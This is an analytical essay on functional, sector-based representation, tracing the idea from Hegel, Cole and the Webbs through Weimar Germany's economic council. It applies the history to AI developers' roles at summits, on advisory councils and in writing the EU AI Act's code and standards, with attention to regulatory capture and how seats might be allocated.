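# Formal Seats for AI Firms in Governance and the Record of Representation by Economic Sector

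## The idea of representation by economic sector

Functional representation gives seats in a public body to occupations or economic sectors instead of places. Ordinary parliaments use territorial representation, in which seats go to the residents of geographical districts, whatever their work. A functional chamber has members for sectors such as banking and farming, and perhaps one for dockers. States have tried versions of this for more than a century. Weimar Germany had a national economic council, and Hong Kong gives some sectors seats in its legislature.

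Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already sit with governments at summits and on advisory councils. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The older arguments about seats for mines, banks and guilds are directly relevant to what place these firms should have in governance, and on what terms.

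A functional seat differs from other ways an industry gets a hearing, though they are easily confused. A minister can refuse to meet a lobbyist, and a government that invites comments in a consultation decides alone what to do with them. An expert may sit at the same table as a seat-holder (the person, firm or association that occupies a functional seat) and may even work for the same company, but the expert is there for what he or she knows. If an appointed AI scientist resigns, the minister looks for another scientist, whereas the AI sector has a claim to fill a vacancy in a seat that belongs to it.

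Real bodies blur this distinction, sometimes on purpose. Under corporatism, the state recognises sector organisations and gives them a part in making or running policy. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), the political scientist Philippe Schmitter observed that governments promoted corporatist practices under labels such as "participation", "mixed representation" and "permanent consultation". Few governments at the time admitted to corporatism, so a body's name is poor evidence of what its members are there to do.

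### The case for sector seats

The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel wanted an assembly of "estates", the broad orders of society, in two chambers. Landowners would attend one in person. Trade and industry would send deputies to the other through their corporations, the associations that already organised each branch of work. Marx copied out the key paragraph in 1843 in *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* before attacking it. In that paragraph, Hegel objects that an electorate of separate individuals is society "dispersed into atomic units", which gather for a single act and then separate again. A corporation exists before and after the election, so its deputy represents a lasting group.

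The French sociologist Émile Durkheim reached a similar proposal because he was worried about isolation. In a 1902 preface to *The Division of Labour in Society*, he argued that the modern state is too distant from individuals to guide them, but that their occupation is close to them, so the occupational group could become a base of political organisation. Schmitter's list of advocates of such arrangements includes Hegel and Durkheim as well as two popes, several Italian fascists and John Maynard Keynes. He concluded that the idea was not exclusive to any one ideology or class.

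The fullest democratic argument came from G. D. H. Cole, the Oxford academic who led the guild socialists. They wanted self-governing guilds of workers to run industry, in place of both capitalists and state officials. In *An Introduction to Social Theory*, Cole (1920) defined the state as a compulsory association of everyone who lives in an area, regardless of their beliefs or work. He concluded that it should deal with whatever affects all those people in more or less the same way. Everyone consumes, so the state should deal with incomes and prices. Coal mining also affects everyone, but it affects miners differently, so a body other than the state should run the mines.

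Cole then attacked the ordinary notion of a representative. He argued that one person's will cannot stand in for another's, let alone for thousands of others, and that a representative can stand only for a definite purpose that a group of people share. A union secretary, for example, represents the members' interest in wages but does not claim to represent them on religion. Parliament claims to represent every citizen on every subject and so, in his words, "represents none of them in anything". He proposed electing a separate body for each main purpose in life and replacing one man, one vote with "as many votes as interests", so that each person would cast a single vote on each interest.

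Cole also argued, much as Hegel had, that trade associations and unions can control their representatives better than district voters can. Voters in a district stop existing as a group once they have voted, so nobody can advise the member or complain in an organised way until the next election. A trade association or union continues to exist, so it can criticise its representative all year round and recall one who does the job badly.

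Beatrice and Sidney Webb, the leading thinkers of the Fabian Society, a British socialist group that favoured gradual reform through the state, had opposed representation by economic sector for decades. By 1920 their opposition had softened somewhat. In *A Constitution for the Socialist Commonwealth of Great Britain* (1920, reissued 2021), they proposed a "social parliament" that would handle social and economic affairs through committees, alongside a political parliament for matters such as defence. The plan was only partly functional representation, though it is often classed that way, because it divided the work by subject but kept ordinary geographical constituencies for electing both parliaments. Organised trades would have had a role at lower levels. *Fabianism and Guild Socialism*, Wright's study of the dispute between Cole and the Webbs, shows that for the Webbs a vocation's self-determination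 came to mean a right to be consulted on matters that directly concerned it. They praised the Swiss railways for giving the railwaymen's union secretary one of the five places on the governing board. Wright doubts that one place in five could give ordinary workers the experience of responsibility that the Webbs by then said they wanted.

### The objections

By 1923 the idea was fashionable enough to reach student journalism. An unsigned Harvard Crimson editorial, *The Butcher, the Baker, the Candlestick-Maker* (1923), cited Germany's council and the new Russian government as signs of a return to class representation, which English politicians had once offered as an answer to the American colonists. That year the Fabian Society also published *Representative government and a parliament of industry* (1923), a book-length study of the German council by the political scientist Herman Finer. The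 council gave critics and advocates a working example to argue over, and the main objections apply to any such body.

Sectors have no natural weights, whereas a territorial system has an obvious default of equal numbers of people per seat. If mining employed a million people and banking a hundred thousand, and each added £100 million a year to national output, allocating seats by headcount would give mining ten for every one of banking's, while allocating them by output would give both the same number. The guild socialist S. G. Hobson, in *The house of Industry*, wanted to turn the House of Lords into an industrial chamber and thought he could work out its electorate from a Census of Production in a week. A census would supply the figures, but somebody would still have to choose between headcount and output. Hobson saw what was at stake when a Tory offered a rival plan, which he mocked in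 *Functional socialism*. It provided for twice as many industrialists as financiers and twice as many trade unionists as industrialists, yet left labour in "a hopeless minority in the House as a whole".

Cole could partly avoid the problem of weighting sectors against each other, because he wanted many bodies rather than a single industrial house. When miners vote among themselves about mining, nobody has to decide how much their votes count relative to bankers' votes. But the problem returns when two bodies disagree. Cole held that the state could not arbitrate, since it would often be a party to the dispute, and that no other functional association could either. Any joint body that arbitrated would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

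Most public questions also cut across sectors. A miner's wage is income, which Cole assigned to the state, but it is also part of running a mine, which he assigned to the miners. Schemes that divided work by subject had the same problem. A writer in The Spectator (1931) proposed two assemblies, each with its own executive, but left the income tax and death duties with the existing Parliament, alongside foreign affairs and defence, even though few measures matter more to industry than taxes.

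Wright thinks Cole tended to assume that people with a common area of interest would agree on policy, when closeness to a subject may well give them more to disagree about. This seems to me the strongest objection to a seat shared by a whole industry. An established firm and a start-up may want opposite licensing rules, and whoever fills the seat will then speak for only one of them.

Another objection is that a person is more than a producer. A miner is also a patient, a parent and someone who lives near the slag heap. In the 1890s the Webbs had treated this as a strength of democracy, in which each person takes orders in the craft they know best and gives orders on the general interest, where they know no more than anyone else. Marx presented it as a contradiction in Hegel, arguing that political rights belong to people as citizens and that a right someone holds through a corporation is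 a privilege of that corporation. Cole could answer the objection because his citizens would vote in every capacity they had, as consumers as well as workers, but this answer is not available to defenders of a chamber that seats only industries.

Finally, the Webbs feared that producers would exploit everyone else. They cited the "homely adage" that nobody can be trusted to be judge in his own case, and saw existing quarrels between unions over who did which job as an early sign of the problem. The guild socialists replied that such selfishness came from capitalism and would fade with it, though Cole still designed an elaborate system to balance consumers against producers. Their reply does not answer the objection when the producers are firms competing for profit.

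### Corporatism from above and from below

Schmitter asked how sector organisations get their position. He defined corporatism as a system in which a small number of organisations each represent their own category of interests. Membership is compulsory, the organisations have no rivals, and the state licenses each one and lets it alone speak for its category. In return, the organisation accepts some control over how it chooses leaders and what it demands. Under pluralism, by contrast, any number of voluntary groups compete, and none needs a licence. Sector seats and corporatism do not always go together. Schmitter noted that France and Weimar Germany had economic councils but were not otherwise very corporatist, while Portugal was heavily corporatist but gave its council no power to decide anything.

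He then divided corporatism into two kinds. In state corporatism, the government imposes the arrangement by eliminating rival associations, decreeing membership and controlling the leaders. His cases include Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Fascist Italy. In societal corporatism, the associations develop the role themselves through mergers and agreements with each other, until officials have little choice but to deal with them. His best examples were Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark, all with competitive elections. *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (2005) adds that the post-war democracies allowed this on the condition that organised groups accepted that parliament came first. Schmitter's explanation that the needs of capitalism at different stages produce the two kinds is much more speculative than the distinction, as he acknowledged.

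Home-grown corporatism is certainly safer for political liberty than the kind a state imposes, but an industry can still restrict who takes part without the state's help. Schmitter's definition requires only that the number of organisations be limited, and he listed several ways this can happen, including government restriction and a "political cartel" that existing participants design "to exclude newcomers".

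### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that regulation, in general, is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). The usual explanation of how this happens comes from another economist, Mancur Olson. If a rule costs fifty million people £1 each and gives the money to five firms, each firm gains £10 million and has good reason to pay lawyers to defend the rule, while the people who lose £1 have little reason to oppose it.

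Dickinson, a law professor, expects the same of AI, with the largest technology companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather rely on general law than on new statutes. But his argument applies to any technology-specific regulation, and firms can capture regulators in the way Stigler described without a formal seat, so denying them one does not stop them from influencing the rules. A seat at least lets the public see which firms are taking part, but it also gives them powers that lobbyists lack.

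Entrenchment is the use of a seat to protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market when a rule comes in. A seat can entrench firms even where the regulator stays honest, if the rules give seat-holders enough votes. It has three observable signs, and each can have an innocent explanation:

- Blocked entry: newcomers apply to operate or expand, and seat-holders refuse or delay them. Some applicants deserve refusal, so the reasons matter, and so does who gave them.
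- Favourable rules: requirements that cost seat-holders less than their rivals. A strict safety test may burden small firms more and still be worth having.
- Seats that rarely change hands, which could mean contented electors or could mean that nobody else had a chance.

Despite his faith in functional bodies, Cole wrote that members of any committee grow loyal to one another and at election time will back a colleague they know to be second-rate, because "we can't let down old Jones".

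### Five design choices

Whether a seat entrenches its holder depends a good deal on details that the theorists tended to leave for later. Five choices cover most of these details.

1. Which sectors are on the list? The list fixes the weights, and a list that predates an industry leaves that industry out.
2. Who chooses the holder? A minister, a trade association, the firms' owners and the firms' workers would send different people to speak for the same sector.
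3. What power comes with the seat? It may be a right to be heard, a vote among many, or entry control, which is power over whether a new firm may start or an existing one may expand. The Webbs' one place in five on a railway board is a long way from a veto.
4. Who supervises the holder? If the answer is other seat-holders from the same industry, the adage about judging one's own case applies in full.
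5. How does the seat end? Cole wanted associations to be able to recall their representatives at any time. That lets a sector get rid of a bad holder. It does nothing for a public that wants the sector itself to give up the seat, which takes an expiry date or an outside body with the power to abolish it.

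## The places AI developers already hold in governance

AI developers take part in government in several ways that stop short of a functional seat. These range from invitations to summits, the weakest role, through advisory councils and the drafting of codes, to a place on the committee that drafts Europe's technical standards. The committee place is the strongest because the law presumes that a firm following those standards complies with it. The roles differ mostly in who picks the participants, whether they vote, and what the government must do with the result.

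### Summits and signatures

The case for admitting companies to international governance goes back at least to *The AI power paradox* (2023) by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, a start-up that would have qualified for a place. They observed that outside China a handful of companies decided what AI models could do, who could have them and how people could use them, and that only these companies understood most of what they were building. They argued that governments could not regulate AI without these companies, and so should invite them to international summits and have them sign any agreement on AI. They did not want companies to have the rights of states, which act on behalf of their citizens, and they conceded that a company may have no democratic legitimacy. But they thought any structure that left out the companies was "doomed to fail".

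Cole would have seated a miners' delegate because miners share a purpose and chose the delegate. Bremmer and Suleyman would seat a company because of what it controls, which is a weaker claim. It lasts only as long as the control does, and they acknowledged that smaller firms might overtake the leaders as models became cheap to copy. Governments also don't usually give people a place in government just because they need their cooperation. A tax office needs taxpayers' records and gets them without seating taxpayers at the treasury. The comparison is imperfect because tax inspectors know what to ask for, while in 2023 few officials knew what to ask an AI company.

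At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments in a document separate from the declaration that governments signed.

AI company leaders joined heads of government at a working lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Alexandr Wang of Meta. They proposed that governments share some oversight with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. Hassabis wanted a standards body under American leadership that would cooperate with other democracies. Amodei asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Altman told them not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", which is in tension with the proposal to share oversight.

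Companies attend G7 summits as guests. The host government chooses them, and the next year's host can invite others instead. They have no vote, and the leaders can issue statements without their agreement, but they get access to seven heads of government together, which few lobbyists ever have.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, advised the leaders to accept the proposal with two changes. Government and civil society should join the companies in writing the standards, and compliance should be compulsory. The commentary predicted that the companies would prefer purely technical standards, which would let governments appear to act without constraining anyone. It also called for rules on conduct, such as access to computing power for smaller developers and audits of how the companies behave. Google and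 Meta are among Brookings' donors, but the standards it recommended would bind both.

The commentary offers two precedents, and neither supports seats for companies. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members are mostly governments, and financial markets shun countries on its blacklist. The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are central banks and bank supervisors, and national regulators enforce its capital rules. Central banks founded the committee in the 1970s. Brookings mistakenly dates it to the 2008 financial crisis, which led to its third set of rules. Banks submit comments on the same terms as everyone else. Both bodies are good evidence that governments can get international standards followed without giving the regulated firms a part in the final decision.

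On 29 September 2026, President Trump and company leaders signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the main promises as independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary.

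The companies seem to have got something in return, since Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reads the accord as federal approval for them to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. They had called antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. But the approval is not a legal exemption. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law, revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Austin worries that the administration can now approve the coordination it likes and punish the coordination it doesn't, especially any agreement to slow down. Because the government can withdraw its approval whenever it wants, the companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

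### Advisory councils

An advisory council, unlike a summit, meets again. Its members have a subject and usually some staff, but all they produce is advice.

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board on President Biden's orders. The secretary chose 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, a governor, a mayor and the heads of an airline and an oil company. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and that November it helped the department produce a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the same week the department ended the memberships of its advisory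 committees, including the board's. The members had no right to stay, so an appointed seat gives a company little security but makes the company easier to remove if the public later wants it out.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is more durable, though each president picks its members afresh. Federal law requires such committees to be fairly balanced, but the members whom the White House announced in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. In October the council was given the job of reporting on the risks of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that a new presidential task force would commission the report, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". A council that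 includes company leaders will therefore help describe the problem of controlling those companies' models. Its advice is not binding, but describing the problem gives it a fair amount of influence over which solutions officials consider.

No company has a seat on the task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its three other leaders, including Ferguson, are also officials. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies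 to report breaches and hacks. Clayton will also help run a working group on the September accord.

On paper, excluding the companies keeps the regulator at a distance from them, but the exclusion probably does not hurt them much. The task force has promised to engage with them throughout its work. Vice President JD Vance is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and on the day of the accord he had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

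Canada has given seats to individuals. On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney named 13 members, one of them ex officio, to a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists their names without their employers. They include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Michelle Zatlyn, who co-founded the internet company Cloudflare, and Patrick Pichette, a former finance chief of Google. The council will advise on the national AI strategy, which covers faster adoption and "national champions" as well as safety. It is supported by a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, and ministers remain accountable for every decision. The announcement does not mention votes, which an advisory body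 has little need for.

Within weeks, the civil society campaign AI by All objected in an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaigners sorted the members by sector and found many from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting, but nobody who clearly represented civil society, and no designated places for labour, disabled people, young people or Indigenous Peoples. They asked for permanent representation instead of one-off exercises such as a 30-day national consultation in 2025, and for a separate nation-to-nation process with Indigenous governments.

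Officially, none of the 13 represents a sector. The campaigners treated them as sector representatives, which is reasonable given how many come from finance and technology. The campaigners want places for civil society, labour, disability communities, equity-seeking groups, youth, non-profits, independent media and human rights organisations. But, as with mining and banking in an industrial chamber, there is no natural way to weight these groups. Somebody would have to decide how many places each gets and who can speak for "youth". The prime minister's method needs no such rules because the prime minister chooses every member.

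### Writing Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives industry three places in governance, and the one with the best safeguards has the least power.

Article 67 of the EU AI Act sets up an advisory forum, whose members the European Commission appoints from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and large firms. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can extend. They elect their own chairs, write opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them, and publish an annual report. The Commission must consult the forum before requesting new technical standards, but it does not have to follow the forum's advice.

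The Code of Practice came closer to making law. It concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which legislators added to the Act late in the negotiations without much detail. The code supplied that detail. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand people and organisations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Article 56 lets the EU's AI Office invite the developers of such models to take part in drawing up the code, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

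As drafting of the code neared its end in 2025, critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the complaint, but they cite an opinion article that one of them, Oueslati, co-wrote, so their paper is not independent evidence for it. The finished code does leave companies a lot of discretion. They choose the safety measures they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice, and the code lists safeguards for AI agents without requiring any of them. The companies may have lobbied for this discretion, or the drafters may have left it because nobody in 2025 knew which safeguards would work.

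Twenty-four developers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused and still opposes it publicly. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, while other developers must show this some other way.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on the finished text. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any firm that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. Drafting these standards gives companies more say over the content of the law than any other role in this section.

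Gardhouse and colleagues describe the committee's members as largely from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society. Academics and campaigners may join, but many do not know about the committee or cannot spare staff for the years of meetings that drafting standards takes, while a large company can pay someone to attend. The Act asks for balanced representation here too, but the Commission does not choose the members as it does for the forum, so nobody can ensure that balance.

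The Commission has to wait for the standards unless the standards process fails, in which case it can issue binding specifications of its own. Late drafting was a key reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. The postponement benefits companies that would have had to comply sooner, whether or not any of them wanted the committee to be slow.

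### Influence without a seat

A formal seat matters only for what it adds to the influence companies already have. The evidence on that influence is patchy, and most of it comes from the United States.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, as a channel of industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control over information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. Companies can use all of these channels without a formal seat. Because the study relies on expert opinion, it cannot show how often companies got their way.

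*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments that businesses, universities, campaigners and others sent to ten US agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. It finds little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, by flooding officials with technical material that nobody else can match. It points instead to industry's advantage in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Only private individuals cited less than businesses.

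That is a useful correction, but the study measures what people sent, not what the agencies did with it. Counting citations also misses a developer's most valuable information, its unpublished knowledge of its own models. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so some of the evidence missing from the firms' own comments probably reached officials through the associations.

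Research on whether comments change rules is mixed. Several of the studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, by Love, looked at 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text in response. Agencies seem to cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. Still, a US agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before finishing it, while advice from Canada's council or the President's science advisers has no guarantee of being considered.

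The pay gap between regulators and AI companies may matter more than any of these channels. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a senior technical job at the EU's AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies, and more than $724,000 in some roles. A regulator that cannot hire people who understand the models will end up relying on the companies for that knowledge, whether or not they have a formal seat.

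A right to be heard would add almost nothing for OpenAI or Google, whose leaders already meet with presidents, but it would add a lot for a small developer without that access. The position of the largest companies would change if they gained a vote, a guaranteed term or power over whether competitors may enter the market.

### Firms instead of sectors

The historical schemes mostly gave their places to whole sectors, often with equal numbers of seats for employers and workers, but at the summits and signings where AI developers get closest to heads of government, the places go to a few named firms.

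Nobody has published criteria for getting onto these lists. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety pledges from seven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of them are among the six signatories Duball names for the 2026 accord. The other two are Nvidia and xAI. Inflection had stopped competing by March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, seven months after *The AI power paradox* argued for giving such companies a role in governance. This turnover is evidence against entrenchment, since one sign of entrenchment is that seats rarely change hands. But a newcomer cannot apply and must wait for an invitation from a government that has recently met with its rivals. SAFA's three founders chose themselves, without an invitation.

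Giving seats to named firms avoids the problem of one deputy speaking for both established firms and start-ups. Altman speaks for OpenAI, and nobody expects him to represent start-ups that compete with it. But firms without seats have no representative, and no association through which to criticise or recall the people who hold them.

Workers are hardly represented. None of the guests that Brookings names at Evian speaks for employees, and neither does any signatory of the accord. The EU forum's categories do not mention trade unions, although civil society could include them. Parity within an AI sector would not fix this, because it would give seats to AI firms' own workers. Engineers at OpenAI have little in common with the call-centre staff whose jobs its models may replace, and those staff belong to other sectors.

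A government that wanted to give seats to the AI sector as a whole, not just its largest firms, would first have to decide who belongs to it. Chipmakers such as Nvidia, banks that train their own models, and the many firms that use models built by others could all claim a place. The government would also have to decide how many seats AI should get relative to other sectors, such as farming.

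## Dividing the economy into seats, as in Weimar's economic council

A government deciding how much representation to give AI developers relative to farmers would face a problem that Germany tried to solve for its whole economy in 1920. The Provisional Reich Economic Council had 326 members from ten groups, who could advise on laws but not vote on them. It lasted almost fourteen years, long enough to see which parts of the design mattered.

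### From workers' councils to 326 seats

The council began as a concession to the workers and soldiers who set up councils all over Germany during the revolution of November 1918. Part of the left wanted these councils to govern in place of a parliament. The Social Democrats who led the government wanted a parliament, and after mass strikes in early 1919 they offered the council movement a place in the constitution. Many trade unionists had feared the councils as rivals. That spring, according to DGB Rechtsschutz, the legal service of Germany's trade union federation, the unions decided it made more sense to use the councils than to fight them.

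Article 165 of the constitution of August 1919 provided for workers' councils in firms, in districts and for the whole country. The district and national councils would join employers and other interested groups in economic councils, with a Reich Economic Council at the top. The government was to show that council every major social or economic bill before sending it to the Reichstag, the elected parliament. The council could also propose such bills itself, and the government had to pass them on to the Reichstag even if it disagreed.

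During the drafting, a committee of the National Assembly added that other groups with a part in the economy should have seats according to their importance, as DGB Rechtsschutz recounts. Nobody defined importance. The officials who settled the numbers had to find room for every association they couldn't afford to offend, and the decree of 4 May 1920 ended up with this:

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
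| Agriculture and forestry | 68 |
| Gardening and fishing | 6 |
| Industry | 68 |
| Commerce, banking and insurance | 44 |
| Transport and public enterprises | 34 |
| Crafts | 36 |
| Consumers | 30 |
| Civil servants and the professions | 16 |
| Named by the Reichsrat, the chamber of the state governments | 12 |
| Named by the national government | 12 |
| Total | 326 |

*Federal Economic Council*, an April 1931 New Republic article urging Americans to set up their own council, lists only 24 seats for transport and omits gardening and fishing, so its figures add up to 310.

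The bargaining produced some reasonable seat numbers. In the 1925 census, farming employed about 30% of German workers, and industry and crafts about 42%. Their seats, 74 and 104, were in nearly the same ratio. Trade, banking and transport employed about 16% and had 78 seats, almost twice as many per worker. The extra seats may have been justified, since a shipping strike or a bank failure hurts everyone else, but the constitution gave no way to judge whether they were.

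Employers and employees had equal numbers in the first six groups, so each side held 128 of those groups' 256 seats, and the 70 other members could decide a vote that split the two sides. Because of this parity, ten extra seats for industry would add five votes to each side and give neither an advantage on a question that divides employers from workers, such as the length of the working day. On a question that divides sectors, such as a tariff on imported grain, farm owners and farmhands may well want the same thing, and then the 68 farming seats act as a block. Parity between employers and employees at AI developers would similarly matter in a dispute over layoffs at OpenAI, but in a dispute with publishers over training data, the engineers and executives would probably vote together.

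Consumers got 30 seats, 9% of the total, although everyone is a consumer, as Cole had pointed out. These seats went to bodies such as municipalities and consumer cooperatives. The 24 members named by the government came closest to being independent members, who represent none of the interests on the body. The Dutch Social and Economic Council later made much greater use of such members. On paper, the decree freed every member from instructions and made each one a representative of the whole nation's economic interests, which Cole would have disliked because he believed in recalling delegates.

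### What the council achieved

Coal was one of the council's first big subjects. Miners had demanded public ownership of the mines since the revolution, and the council took up the question in 1920. Its employers and workers could not agree, and the mines stayed private.

Later the council worked on reparations, rents, cartels, prices and exports, usually in response to an emergency. The New Republic, which wanted America to copy the idea, praised the council for clarifying facts and helping the ministries. But it conceded that the German government had not accepted the policies the council recommended and that the council had not calmed the conflict between interests. Archivportal-D, the online catalogue of Germany's archives, also describes the council's influence on parliament's economic and social decisions as limited, and it is hard to name a major law that the council shaped.

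The unions, which had half the seats in the main groups, were also dissatisfied. In 1928, when the council had existed for eight years, the main union federation published a programme for "economic democracy". In it, the federation argued that workers had gained real influence on social policy but had practically no say on economic matters above the level of the single firm. *Zur Theorie und Praxis der Mitbestimmung* (Napp-Zinn and Schachtschabel, 1964), a study of workers' participation in management, describes the programme at length. The unions wanted more power, so they had an incentive to play down what they already had, but they could hardly have written this if the council had worked.

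The council competed with the Reichstag, which already had many members from farm leagues, unions and employers' associations, and those members could vote. Ministers needed a deal among the parties, and the council's approval was neither required nor a substitute for one. From 1930, governments ruled largely by the president's emergency decrees, which left even the Reichstag with little to do.

The full council held no meetings after 1923. The New Republic says that plenary sessions had proved unwieldy. Hyperinflation that year must also have made it harder to pay for bringing 326 members to Berlin. Members had also stopped acting along the lines of their ten groups. Archivportal-D records that conflicts between employers and employees led the council to regroup its members into three divisions, for employers, employees and everybody else.

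The work moved to eleven standing committees. The two most important, on economic policy and on social policy, had thirty members each, and the economic committee had nine subcommittees on subjects such as coal, timber and foreign trade. They had permanent staff and could call in experts. This seems to have suited everyone, but most of the careful allocation of seats in 1920 applied to an assembly that met for only three years, and after that influence depended on who got onto a committee of thirty.

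English readers mostly knew the council from Finer, who was in Berlin in 1922 and described the full chamber shortly before it stopped meeting. Later historians long treated the council as a typical case of failed revolutionary hopes. In *Politik der Ökonomie*, Hederer (2024) argues for taking it more seriously, as an attempt to replace ideological confrontation with practical cooperation. But Hederer agrees that the Weimar Republic left very little room for such politics, and places the council uncomfortably between business and politics, and between the experts and parliament.

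A government bill before the Reichstag in 1931 would have cut the council's membership to 151 and given it a firmer legal position. The bill never became law, and Germany never set up the district economic councils meant to support the national one, so the provisional council was the only one the republic ever had. The Nazis broke up the free trade unions in May 1933, which removed one half of the council's design, and dissolved the council itself on 31 March 1934. They still called their state corporative, but Bowen, a historian of German corporatist thought, observes that its sector bodies served as tools of state control.

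### Dividing a hundred seats

Germany's officials settled the seat numbers by negotiation because no calculation could supply them. A hypothetical US chamber with 100 seats for five sectors (AI developers, farming, banking, trucking and hospitals) shows why. The figures below are rough, heavily rounded estimates for the mid-2020s. "AI developers" means firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose main business is training models, and "market value" means what investors think the firms in a sector are worth.

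| Sector | People employed | Seats by employment | Market value | Seats by market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 30,000 | 0 | $2.0 trillion | 40 |
| Farming | 2.2 million | 20 | $0.05 trillion | 1 |
| Banking | 1.8 million | 16 | $2.6 trillion | 52 |
| Trucking | 1.5 million | 14 | $0.15 trillion | 3 |
| Hospitals | 5.5 million | 50 | $0.2 trillion | 4 |
| Total | about 11 million | 100 | $5.0 trillion | 100 |

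Each sector gets a share of the 100 seats equal to its share of the total. When seats are allocated by employment, the AI developers' 30,000 employees come to 0.27 of a seat, which rounds to zero, and the hospitals get half the chamber. By market value, the AI developers get 40 seats and the hospitals get four.

Better data would not help much. If AI developers had ten times as many employees, perhaps because the count included contractors who label data, they would still get only three seats by employment. By market value, they would still get 25 seats if investors halved their valuation, and 57 if investors doubled it.

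The measures also depend on choices about what to count. Most American farms belong to families and most hospitals are non-profit or public, so they have no stock market value. If the chamber counted farmers' net worth, which is around $4 trillion and mostly in land, farming would go from 1 seat to 45 and the AI developers would drop to 22. Google's AI laboratory is part of Alphabet, and adding all of Alphabet to the AI sector at, say, $4 trillion would give AI 67 of the 100 seats, although most of that value comes from advertising.

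The council France set up in 1925 had a small version of this problem. The New Republic reports that it had 47 delegates, of whom nine represented consumers, eight capital and thirty labour. Eleven of the thirty labour delegates represented management, and counting them with capital instead would give each side nineteen.

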